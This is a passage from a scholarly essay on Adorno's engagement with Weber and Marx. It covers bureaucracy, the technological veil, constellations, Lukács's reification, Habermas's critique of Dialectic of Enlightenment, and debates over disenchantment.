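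Adorno's economic claim is harder to accept. He gave no figures for it, and he applied it to all countries, although Japan was then growing very fast on a small military budget. He also held that conflicts between the blocs were domestic antagonisms in disguise, but he proposed this as a subject for research and did not demonstrate it.

### Who controls production

Up to this point Weber could have agreed with much of the description. The decisive disagreement is over why bureaucracies dominate people. Weber tended to see domination as inherent in rational administration, whereas Adorno thought it came from control over material production and that bureaucratic procedures concealed this. Adorno agreed that bureaucracy and power go together in practice, but he attributed this to officials having become independent under existing economic conditions. He thought a society could in principle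 administer things without giving administrators power over people.

Adorno therefore saw the bureaucrat and the manager as "scapegoats" of the administered world. He pointed to the fascists, who had railed against inhuman officials but, once in power, kept the old state and city offices and added a second bureaucracy, the party's. The resulting confusion of powers favored the leader. Adorno concluded that people who attack bureaucracy and demand more direct relations, while leaving ownership as it is, almost inevitably help bring about direct rule.

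The Soviet Union is an obvious counterexample, since the Bolsheviks had abolished private ownership of industry and bureaucratic rule had become harsher. Adorno called this the strongest argument against him and noted that Weber had already been able to use it. He replied that Russia had lacked workers with the skills and habits that industry requires. In Western Europe it had taken centuries of coercion to turn dispossessed farmers into a workforce. The Soviet leaders used the same coercion to do it in a few decades, and in the process their bureaucracy became autonomous. Adorno said that he was not excusing the horrors, but he argued that they resulted from particular historical pressures and did not follow necessarily from the concept of rational planning.

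The reply shows that one case cannot establish Weber's rule, since backwardness and forced industrialization might also explain the outcome. But it better explains how the bureaucracy became so powerful than why the bureaucracy stayed so powerful. By 1964 the Soviet Union had been an industrial power for decades, and Adorno could only suggest that some sectors might still lack skills. Party bureaucracies also ruled East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which had skilled industrial workers before the Communists took over. The Soviet Union had imposed its model on both countries, so they are not clean tests, but they make a shortage of skills seem less likely to be the main cause.

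Adorno could instead have answered that Soviet officials dominated because they controlled production. This would fit his own theory but concede a good deal to Weber, because when private owners disappear, someone still has to decide what the factories make, and the administration is the most likely to do so. To meet Weber's challenge, Adorno would have had to describe a way of controlling production that prevented administrators from becoming the new masters, and he does not do this in the lectures.

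### The technological veil

Many people in the 1960s blamed technology for the constraints of modern life. Adorno called this mistake the "technological veil", a term he and Horkheimer had introduced some twenty years earlier. In his account, money had once hidden social relations by appearing to have value in itself. Repeated inflations had ended people's belief in that value, and technology now hid social relations instead. When people see goods, programs and opinions becoming standardized, they conclude that machines require it. Adorno answered that firms had developed technology in one direction, toward lower production costs, and that the profit motive had held back techniques that might have allowed more variety or decentralization.

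Adorno admitted that this is difficult to prove. Existing machines were already shaped by the society that built them, so anyone who says "technology forces us" can point to real machines that do impose the constraint. The alternative technology does not exist, so nobody can inspect it. Adorno's example was nuclear power, which he said was always too expensive for peaceful use, although nothing was too expensive for annihilation. The contrast reveals something about governments' priorities, but it does not show that profit was the obstacle. A reactor uses up labor and materials under any form of ownership, and a planned economy would have to count them too.

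In the same lecture, Adorno connected the veil with Weber's idea of means and ends. He thought people had come to love technology for its own sake and had stopped asking what it was for. *Dialectic of Enlightenment* also described means turning into ends, but it traced this to the first attempts to master nature. In 1964 Adorno emphasized much more who owns the machines.

### Weber's method as a model

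In *Negative Dialectics*, his main philosophical work, published in German in 1966, Adorno (2001) presents Weber as an example of how to think about a historical object. Weber had refused to begin *The Protestant Ethic* with a textbook definition of the spirit of capitalism, one that names a class of things and then the feature that sets one member apart. He held that a historical concept has to be "gradually composed" from parts taken from historical reality, so any definition comes at the end.

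Weber treated capitalism in this way. The desire for gain is not enough to identify it, since people have wanted gain in every age. In capitalism this desire is directed at market opportunities and uses capital accounting. The firm employs free labor, is separate from the household, and needs bookkeeping and a predictable legal system. None of these features defines capitalism alone, but together they show what is particular about it.

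Adorno called such an arrangement of concepts a constellation. He got the word from his friend Walter Benjamin, whose book on German tragic drama he had probably read in the late 1920s, according to Helmling's *Constellation and Critique*. Adorno compared the method to opening a safe with a combination of numbers instead of a single key. He also took Weber's word "composed" in its musical sense. A composer makes choices, but the piece succeeds only if those choices no longer seem arbitrary and the result holds together by itself.

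Adorno therefore expected more of a constellation than Weber did of an ideal type. An ideal type is a researcher's tool and can be replaced with a more useful one, whereas a constellation is supposed to disclose the history contained in the object. Adorno had already proposed rescuing the ideal type along these lines in the lectures, and he acknowledged that Weber would have fought the proposal "tooth and nail". Weber would have had a reason to object, because a researcher can compare a case with an ideal type and record how far the case departs, but Adorno provided no comparable way to tell whether a constellation has left out something essential.

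Adorno suspected that Weber, by emphasizing rationality, left out the class relationship that the exchange of equivalents keeps reproducing. A worker and an employer may trade labor for wages at the going rate, but when the contract ends, the employer still owns the factory and the worker still has to look for work. Weber did include free labor in his list of the conditions of calculation. Adorno's complaint must be that Weber treated it as one condition among several, when it should have been at the center.

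### Against Lukács

Adorno thought that Lukács had made the opposite mistake by relying on a single concept, reification. In *Negative Dialectics* he argued that dialectics cannot be reduced to any isolated category, including this one. He also objected that reification, as he understood it, is a form of consciousness, so a theory centered on it directs attention to how social relations appear to people. But people suffer from the relations themselves, which "damn human beings to powerlessness and apathy". Adorno wrote that reification is a side effect compared with the possibility of total catastrophe.

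Adorno replaced it with the exchange principle, the rule that unlike things and people are treated as equivalents to be traded for profit. Exchange really takes place, but it violates its own principle because a trade between formal equals leaves one side in the power of the other. This gives rise to false ideas about the market, and correcting those ideas would not change the trade itself.

Adorno also distrusted Lukács's remedy for reification. Lukács had expected things to dissolve into the human processes behind them once the workers understood their position. To Adorno this sounded like another attempt at mastery, in which the mind tolerates nothing that it has not made. He thought that a reconciled society would let what is alien remain distant and different. He also doubted that an unreified past had ever existed. The meaningful ages that the young Lukács had longed for had their own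 inhuman institutions, and Adorno mentioned pictures of medieval towns in which an execution looks like popular entertainment.

Kinzel (2026), in *Reification, Abstraction, Idealism*, partly defends Lukács. On her reading, reification originates in society itself and is not an error in how people think about it. In a society organized around commodity exchange, people already encounter the world as isolated facts under fixed laws, and their theories and categories reflect this. She adds that Lukács criticized capitalism for suppressing the qualitative human content of work, which is close to what Adorno called the non-identical, meaning whatever a concept leaves out of the thing it names.

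Kinzel thinks the real problem lies in Lukács's account of revolution, which takes from Hegel the demand that consciousness and reality, theory and practice, form a unity. When Lukács wrote about party organization, he saw that workers were divided and might fail. But he then described these divisions as mere moments in the unified development of one class consciousness, and so lost much of that insight.

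Her defense of Lukács answers the charge that he was concerned only with consciousness, because he too regarded the sale of labor power as a real event. It is much less effective against Adorno's suspicion of a subject that wants to recognize itself in everything, and Kinzel's own criticism of Lukács's demand for unity supports that suspicion. Adorno did not give up the concept of reification, although he had demoted it. In the last lecture of 1964 he had said that, on the subjective side, describing reified consciousness was probably the most important task of the time, and that the
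main task remaining on that side was to shatter this consciousness.

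## What commentators count as Weberian, and what they dispute

Adorno took so much from both Marx and Weber that his readers still disagree about which of them he followed. The combination is sometimes called "Weberian Marxism", a phrase the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty introduced in *Adventures of the Dialectic* (1955). Félix (2023), in *O "Marxismo Weberiano"*, points out that Merleau-Ponty never defined it. He seems to have meant an attitude to history that he found in the best Marxists, who had accepted that events have many sides and that historians choose how to interpret them.

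The sociologist Michael Löwy later gave the phrase more content. He argued that Marx and Weber both saw capitalism as a world in which abstractions rule individuals, impersonal relations replace personal dependence, and accumulation becomes an end in itself. He also argued that both thought capitalism and a bureaucratic state depend on each other. In *Theory in Weberian Marxism*, Dahms (2011) defines Weberian Marxists as those who treat the two theories as complementary, including both Lukács and Jürgen Habermas. Adorno fits Löwy's description easily but fits Dahms's less well, because he thought that Weber had not put the class relationship at the center of his theory, and that one therefore could not simply add Weber to Marx.

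Félix objects to the label "Weberian Marxism". Marx took concepts from the economists David Ricardo and Adam Smith, and she asks whether that would make him a Ricardian. She also thinks that a shared diagnosis matters little, because Marx wanted the workers to overthrow capitalism and Weber considered capitalism inevitable. István Mészáros, a pupil of Lukács, complained that admirers of Weberian Marxism rely on *History and Class Consciousness*, an early work that Lukács himself came to criticize. These are good reasons not to use the phrase as the name of a political movement, but it does less harm as a description of where someone's concepts come from, if the writer names those concepts.

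### A turn from Marx to Weber?

Many commentators make a stronger claim, that Horkheimer, Adorno and Marcuse moved from Marx toward Weber around the mid-1940s. Vasconcellos describes this influential reading and cites the philosopher Seyla Benhabib for part of it. In the 1930s Horkheimer's circle had drawn on several social sciences to renew Marxism and looked for ways in which capitalism might end. On this reading, they later saw modern society as a closed system without structural contradictions, and their critique of instrumental reason lost contact with how society was developing.

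Friedrich Pollock's theory of state capitalism supports this reading. Pollock, an economist at the Institute of Social Research, developed it in a series of articles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodor W. Adorno* summarizes. He argued that between the wars the governments of fascist Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States had begun to plan and regulate production, distribution and consumption. He concluded that state control had neutralized class conflict and softened economic crises. If he was right, Lukács's argument about capitalism no longer worked, because Lukács had relied on crises to show that the system as a whole was irrational. Critics would then have to turn to administration, which was Weber's subject. But Pollock differed from Weber on planning, since Weber thought that a fully planned economy would lose the ability to calculate exactly.

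Pollock was supposed to contribute a chapter to *Dialectic of Enlightenment* but never did, and Adorno rejected his conclusion. In a 1942 essay quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adorno insisted that society was still divided between those who owned the means of production and those who did not. He thought the gap in power between them had grown, with "extreme power and extreme impotence directly confronting one another". He argued that big business and its technology had taken such hold of people's imagination that they had forgotten hostile classes existed and could hardly conceive of things being otherwise. Pollock took the decline of open conflict as a sign that the conflict had lost its force, whereas Adorno held that a class can exist without its members knowing it. Adorno's view is hard to refute because it can explain both quiet and unrest, although his claim about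 ownership can be checked.

The 1947 edition of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* softened the Marxist vocabulary of the 1944 typescript, but this is weaker evidence of a turn toward Weber than it looks. Horkheimer and Adorno may have changed their minds, or they may have been cautious about what they put into print, and the changes in wording alone don't show which. The typescript already combined Marxist terms with the disenchantment of the world, the story of Odysseus and the attack on calculating reason, so the Weberian themes did not replace the Marxist terms.

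Vasconcellos gives another reason to doubt that an interest in Weber meant losing sight of contradictions. In a 1964 lecture, Marcuse used Weber's own concepts to identify them. Weber's bureaucracy runs on predictable rules but cannot set its own goals, so an outside power comes to control it. In a mass democracy that power may be a charismatic leader, the least predictable kind of ruler in Weber's scheme. The lecture shows that a Marxist could use Weber, but it is limited evidence about the 1940s because Marcuse gave it twenty years later.

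Adorno did give up one important part of Marxism. He still believed in class domination but no longer expected the dominated class to end it. In the 1960s he agreed with Pollock that production, distribution and consumption were now administered jointly. Lukács had placed the workers half outside bourgeois society, but Adorno thought that welfare states had since drawn them in. The failure of revolution in the West, Stalinism and the rise of fascism are enough to explain why he gave up this expectation, without reference to Weber. Losing it left him with no group whose standpoint a critic could adopt, and he concluded that one could attack society only where it was "inconsistent with itself".

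### Habermas on the narrowing of reason

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), who had been Adorno's student and assistant, thought the trouble lay in what his teachers had accepted from Weber. In *The Theory of Communicative Action*, Habermas (1984) traced a line from Weber through Lukács to Horkheimer and Adorno, and argued that all of them measured rationalization by means-end rationality alone. Boucher (2007), in *Wrong Turn*, sets out the argument in detail, although he opposes it. Weber had described two processes. In one, religious worldviews gave way to separate fields of science, morality and art. In the other, firms and state offices organized themselves for efficiency. But in analyzing modern society, Weber took the capitalist firm as his model and treated its rationality as the only kind a society could develop. This makes the iron cage look like a result of reason as such, whereas Habermas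 thought it resulted from letting one kind of reason crowd out the others.

Habermas thought that Lukács, Horkheimer and Adorno could not correct this mistake because they all pictured the mind as a single subject facing a world of objects, which it can either represent or act on. In that picture, reason consists of knowledge and control, and more reason brings more control. He complained that reification had therefore remained "a category of the philosophy of consciousness", and that the Frankfurt School looked for it in the attitudes and behavior of individuals.

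Habermas's alternative starts from conversation. Suppose a nurse tells a colleague to take the night shift because Maria is ill. The colleague can dispute whether Maria is ill, whether the nurse has any right to ask, or whether the nurse is sincere and not just avoiding the shift herself. These objections challenge what Habermas calls claims to truth, rightness and sincerity. The nurse uses communicative rationality if she answers with reasons, and means-end rationality if she tries to get the same result by threatening to report the colleague for lateness. Habermas argued that people depend on giving and accepting reasons whenever they coordinate their actions by agreement, and that this kind of rationality is therefore as basic to social life as calculation.

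In *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity*, Habermas (1987) turned the argument against *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. Once religion no longer held science, morality and art together, each could develop by its own logic. Weber saw this as a source of endless conflict between values, but Habermas saw mainly a gain, since people could now ask whether a statement was true without also asking whether it was pious. He accused Horkheimer and Adorno of noticing only that reason had been weakened. Their book, he wrote, does not do justice to the curiosity that drives science beyond useful results, the universal principles in constitutions and democratic procedures, or the experiences that avant-garde art makes possible.

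The criticism is most convincing about law. Someone jailed without trial can invoke a rule against the official responsible, and a theory that treats rights as one more unfounded belief cannot easily explain why this matters. Horkheimer and Adorno could have replied that such rules protected few people in Germany after 1933, but this shows how easily a regime can destroy legal institutions, not that the principles behind them were only a disguise for power. The criticism is less convincing about art because, as Habermas acknowledged, Adorno later devoted *Aesthetic Theory* to what survives of mimesis in avant-garde works.

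According to Boucher, Habermas agreed with Weber that particular values conflict, but thought Weber had confused them with the general standards by which people assess claims. People with rival ideals can still give each other reasons, and Habermas expected this common practice of argument to provide the unity that religion had once supplied. But sharing this practice does not guarantee agreement. To take Weber's example of the Sermon on the Mount, someone who turns the other cheek and someone who resists evil can argue in good faith for years and still disagree.

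Boucher argues that Habermas moved closer to Weber than his teachers had. Lukács and the older Frankfurt School had interpreted Weber using Marx's analysis of the commodity, whereas Habermas interpreted all of them using Weber's theory of rationalization. He objected when markets and bureaucracies intruded on everyday life, but he thought they should run largely by their own rules in the economy and the state, because a complex society needs them. Adorno would have found this hard to accept, since the relation between worker and employer is part of the economy, which Habermas was willing to leave largely to the market.

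Habermas also found much in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* that comes from Nietzsche. Nietzsche had argued that instincts people cannot discharge outward turn inward, and that this is how human beings acquired a conscience and an inner life. He connected this self-denial with the mastery of nature and with institutions that force people into renunciation. Horkheimer and Adorno's history of the self follows Nietzsche closely here and owes much less to Weber's account of the Puritans.

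### Can reason condemn itself?

Habermas's best-known objection is that *Dialectic of Enlightenment* undermines its own argument. Marxist critics of ideology had relied on a distinction between valid claims and claims that merely serve someone's power. They could show, for instance, that an economist who praised free exchange was defending employers. Habermas argued that Horkheimer and Adorno turned the same suspicion on reason itself. If all reason has become an instrument of power, so has the reasoning in their book. He called this a performative contradiction, meaning that the act of making a claim conflicts with the claim itself. A critic needs at least one uncorrupted criterion to explain "the corruption of all rational criteria".

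Habermas compared how Nietzsche and Adorno dealt with the problem. Nietzsche fell back on a theory of power that classed forces as noble or base, although by his own account no theory could claim to be true. Adorno saw the contradiction and did not try to resolve it. He offered no general theory of reason and criticized particular ideas one at a time, from within. Habermas respected this consistency, but he thought remaining in a paradox was justified only if there was no way out, and he believed communicative reason offered one.

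The objection succeeds only if the book condemns all reason. Habermas quotes a passage from its closing notes in which philosophy takes bourgeois ideals seriously, without making allowances. He treats the passage as a leftover from the group's earlier work, but it is still part of the book, as is the preface's commitment to enlightened thinking.

Amy Allen builds on this ambivalence in one of the replies reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She thinks the book's unresolved tension is deliberate and encourages readers to watch for the dangers of enlightenment while remaining committed to it. Her reply addresses the contradiction, because people can fear what reason does without claiming that it is nothing but power, but it doesn't establish which kinds of reasoning to trust. In another reply, Noppen reads the book as preparation for a positive concept of enlightenment that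 Horkheimer and Adorno had not yet worked out. This explains why the book lacks the foundations Habermas looked for, but his demand remains unmet because they never wrote the sequel.

Axel Honneth, a later Frankfurt philosopher, reads the book as an attempt to make people see their society differently through stories, exaggeration and startling combinations of words. After reading the comparison of Odysseus's rowers with factory workers, for example, a reader may notice what his own job keeps him from hearing. Such a book does not need the foundations that a theory needs. But propaganda also changes how people see things, so readers who want to know whether the new picture is accurate will have to ask for reasons.

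The introduction to a collection of new readings, *Dialectic of Enlightenment at 80* (Berlin Journal of Critical Theory, 2025), notes that Honneth himself did not think such criticism could stand on its own. Two contributors try to strengthen the case. Henry Pickford argues that the book's detractors conceive of reason too narrowly, as a device for calculating with propositions. Arvi Särkelä argues that a contradiction can sometimes show readers what a consistent statement would not convey.

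Freyenhagen (2024), in *Why Professor Habermas would fail a class on "Dialectic of Enlightenment"*, imagines grading Habermas's chapter as a student's coursework and finds it unreflective. He reads *Dialectic of Enlightenment* as a kind of self-therapy that unsettles the complacent belief that modernity is the summit of moral progress. A therapy may use contradictions, and even an invented history, if they help. This answers the charge of contradiction, but if the story that leads from magic to fascism is a fiction, it is no longer an alternative to Weber's explanation of how the modern West arose.

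All four replies concern the book's logic and the kind of writing it is. They do little to answer Habermas's other complaint, that the book overlooks what science, law and art have achieved. Even a reader who has lost all complacency about modernity can still ask, for example, whether a constitution is better than rule by decree.

The immanent critique that Adorno practiced in the 1960s can be defended more simply. In *Dossier Fabian Freyenhagen*, a Spanish collection of his papers, Freyenhagen gives the example of critics who show, without needing a universal standard, that growing inequality harms democratic politics. Such criticism avoids the contradiction as long as some of a society's ideals still matter to its people.

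### Was the world disenchanted at all?

In *The Myth of Disenchantment* (2017), Jason Josephson-Storm, a scholar of religion, disputes the assumption, shared by Weber, Adorno and Habermas, that modern people had left magic behind, whatever had taken its place. He argues that belief in spirits and magic remained common in Europe and America, even among the scientists and scholars who had supposedly put an end to it. Marie and Pierre Curie attended séances in Paris with the Italian medium Eusapia Palladino. Weber himself stayed in 1913 and 1914 at Ascona, a Swiss village that attracted mystics, neo-pagans and other opponents of modern life, a few years before he gave his lecture on disenchantment.

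Coudert, in *Rethinking Max Weber's Theory of Disenchantment*, argues that the science of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries created new forms of enchantment. When a frightened servant told the chemist Robert Boyle one night that a leg of veal was glowing in the dark, Boyle had it brought to his bedroom, sent for another, and studied them until the early hours. In 1780 Benjamin Franklin wrote that people might one day free heavy loads from gravity and cure every disease, including old age. Fashionable Frenchwomen celebrated the success of smallpox inoculation by wearing a hair ornament that showed a serpent coiled around an olive tree with the sun rising behind it. Coudert concedes that the world became more rationalized in many respects, but holds that new enchantments have always replaced the old ones.

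If disenchantment means that hardly anyone still believes in magic, Josephson-Storm has good evidence against it. But Weber's claim in the Munich lecture concerned what people regard as explicable in principle. Coudert's examples fit this claim rather well. Boyle was delighted by the veal, and he examined it instead of asking what spirit lived in it. Franklin put his hopes in "the power of man over matter". Coudert uses "enchantment" to mean wonder, and people can feel wonder at something they expect to explain. Even the Curies treated the séances as a subject for investigation.

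People who appeal to spirits for help are a harder case for Weber, who said that nobody needed to do so any longer. One can defend his claim as a description of institutions. An engineer who reports on a collapsed bridge cannot name a curse as the cause, whatever she believes in private, and courts and insurance companies follow the same rule. But this defense leaves out part of why disenchantment mattered to Weber, who connected it with whether life and death still have a meaning. A widow who calculates insurance premiums for a living but expects to speak to her husband at a séance has not lost that meaning.

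Horkheimer and Adorno's claim that enlightenment becomes mythical concerns the way people resign themselves to what exists, so the number of people who believe in ghosts could not confirm or refute it. The historical evidence does count against their account of magic giving way to myth and myth to science, because the older beliefs survived alongside the newer ones. Mimesis may also have survived more widely than they supposed.

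Adorno knew that superstition had not died out. In the early 1950s he studied the astrology column of the *Los Angeles Times*, which combined horoscopes with practical advice about pleasing superiors and keeping work separate from pleasure. He thought it appealed to readers who felt dependent on a society they could not understand, since the stars are just as impersonal and cannot be argued with either. This explanation is plausible for newspaper horoscopes, but with it his theory can explain the survival of superstition as easily as its decline. It also does not fit the Curies, who went to the medium Eusapia Palladino to find out whether physicists had missed something.
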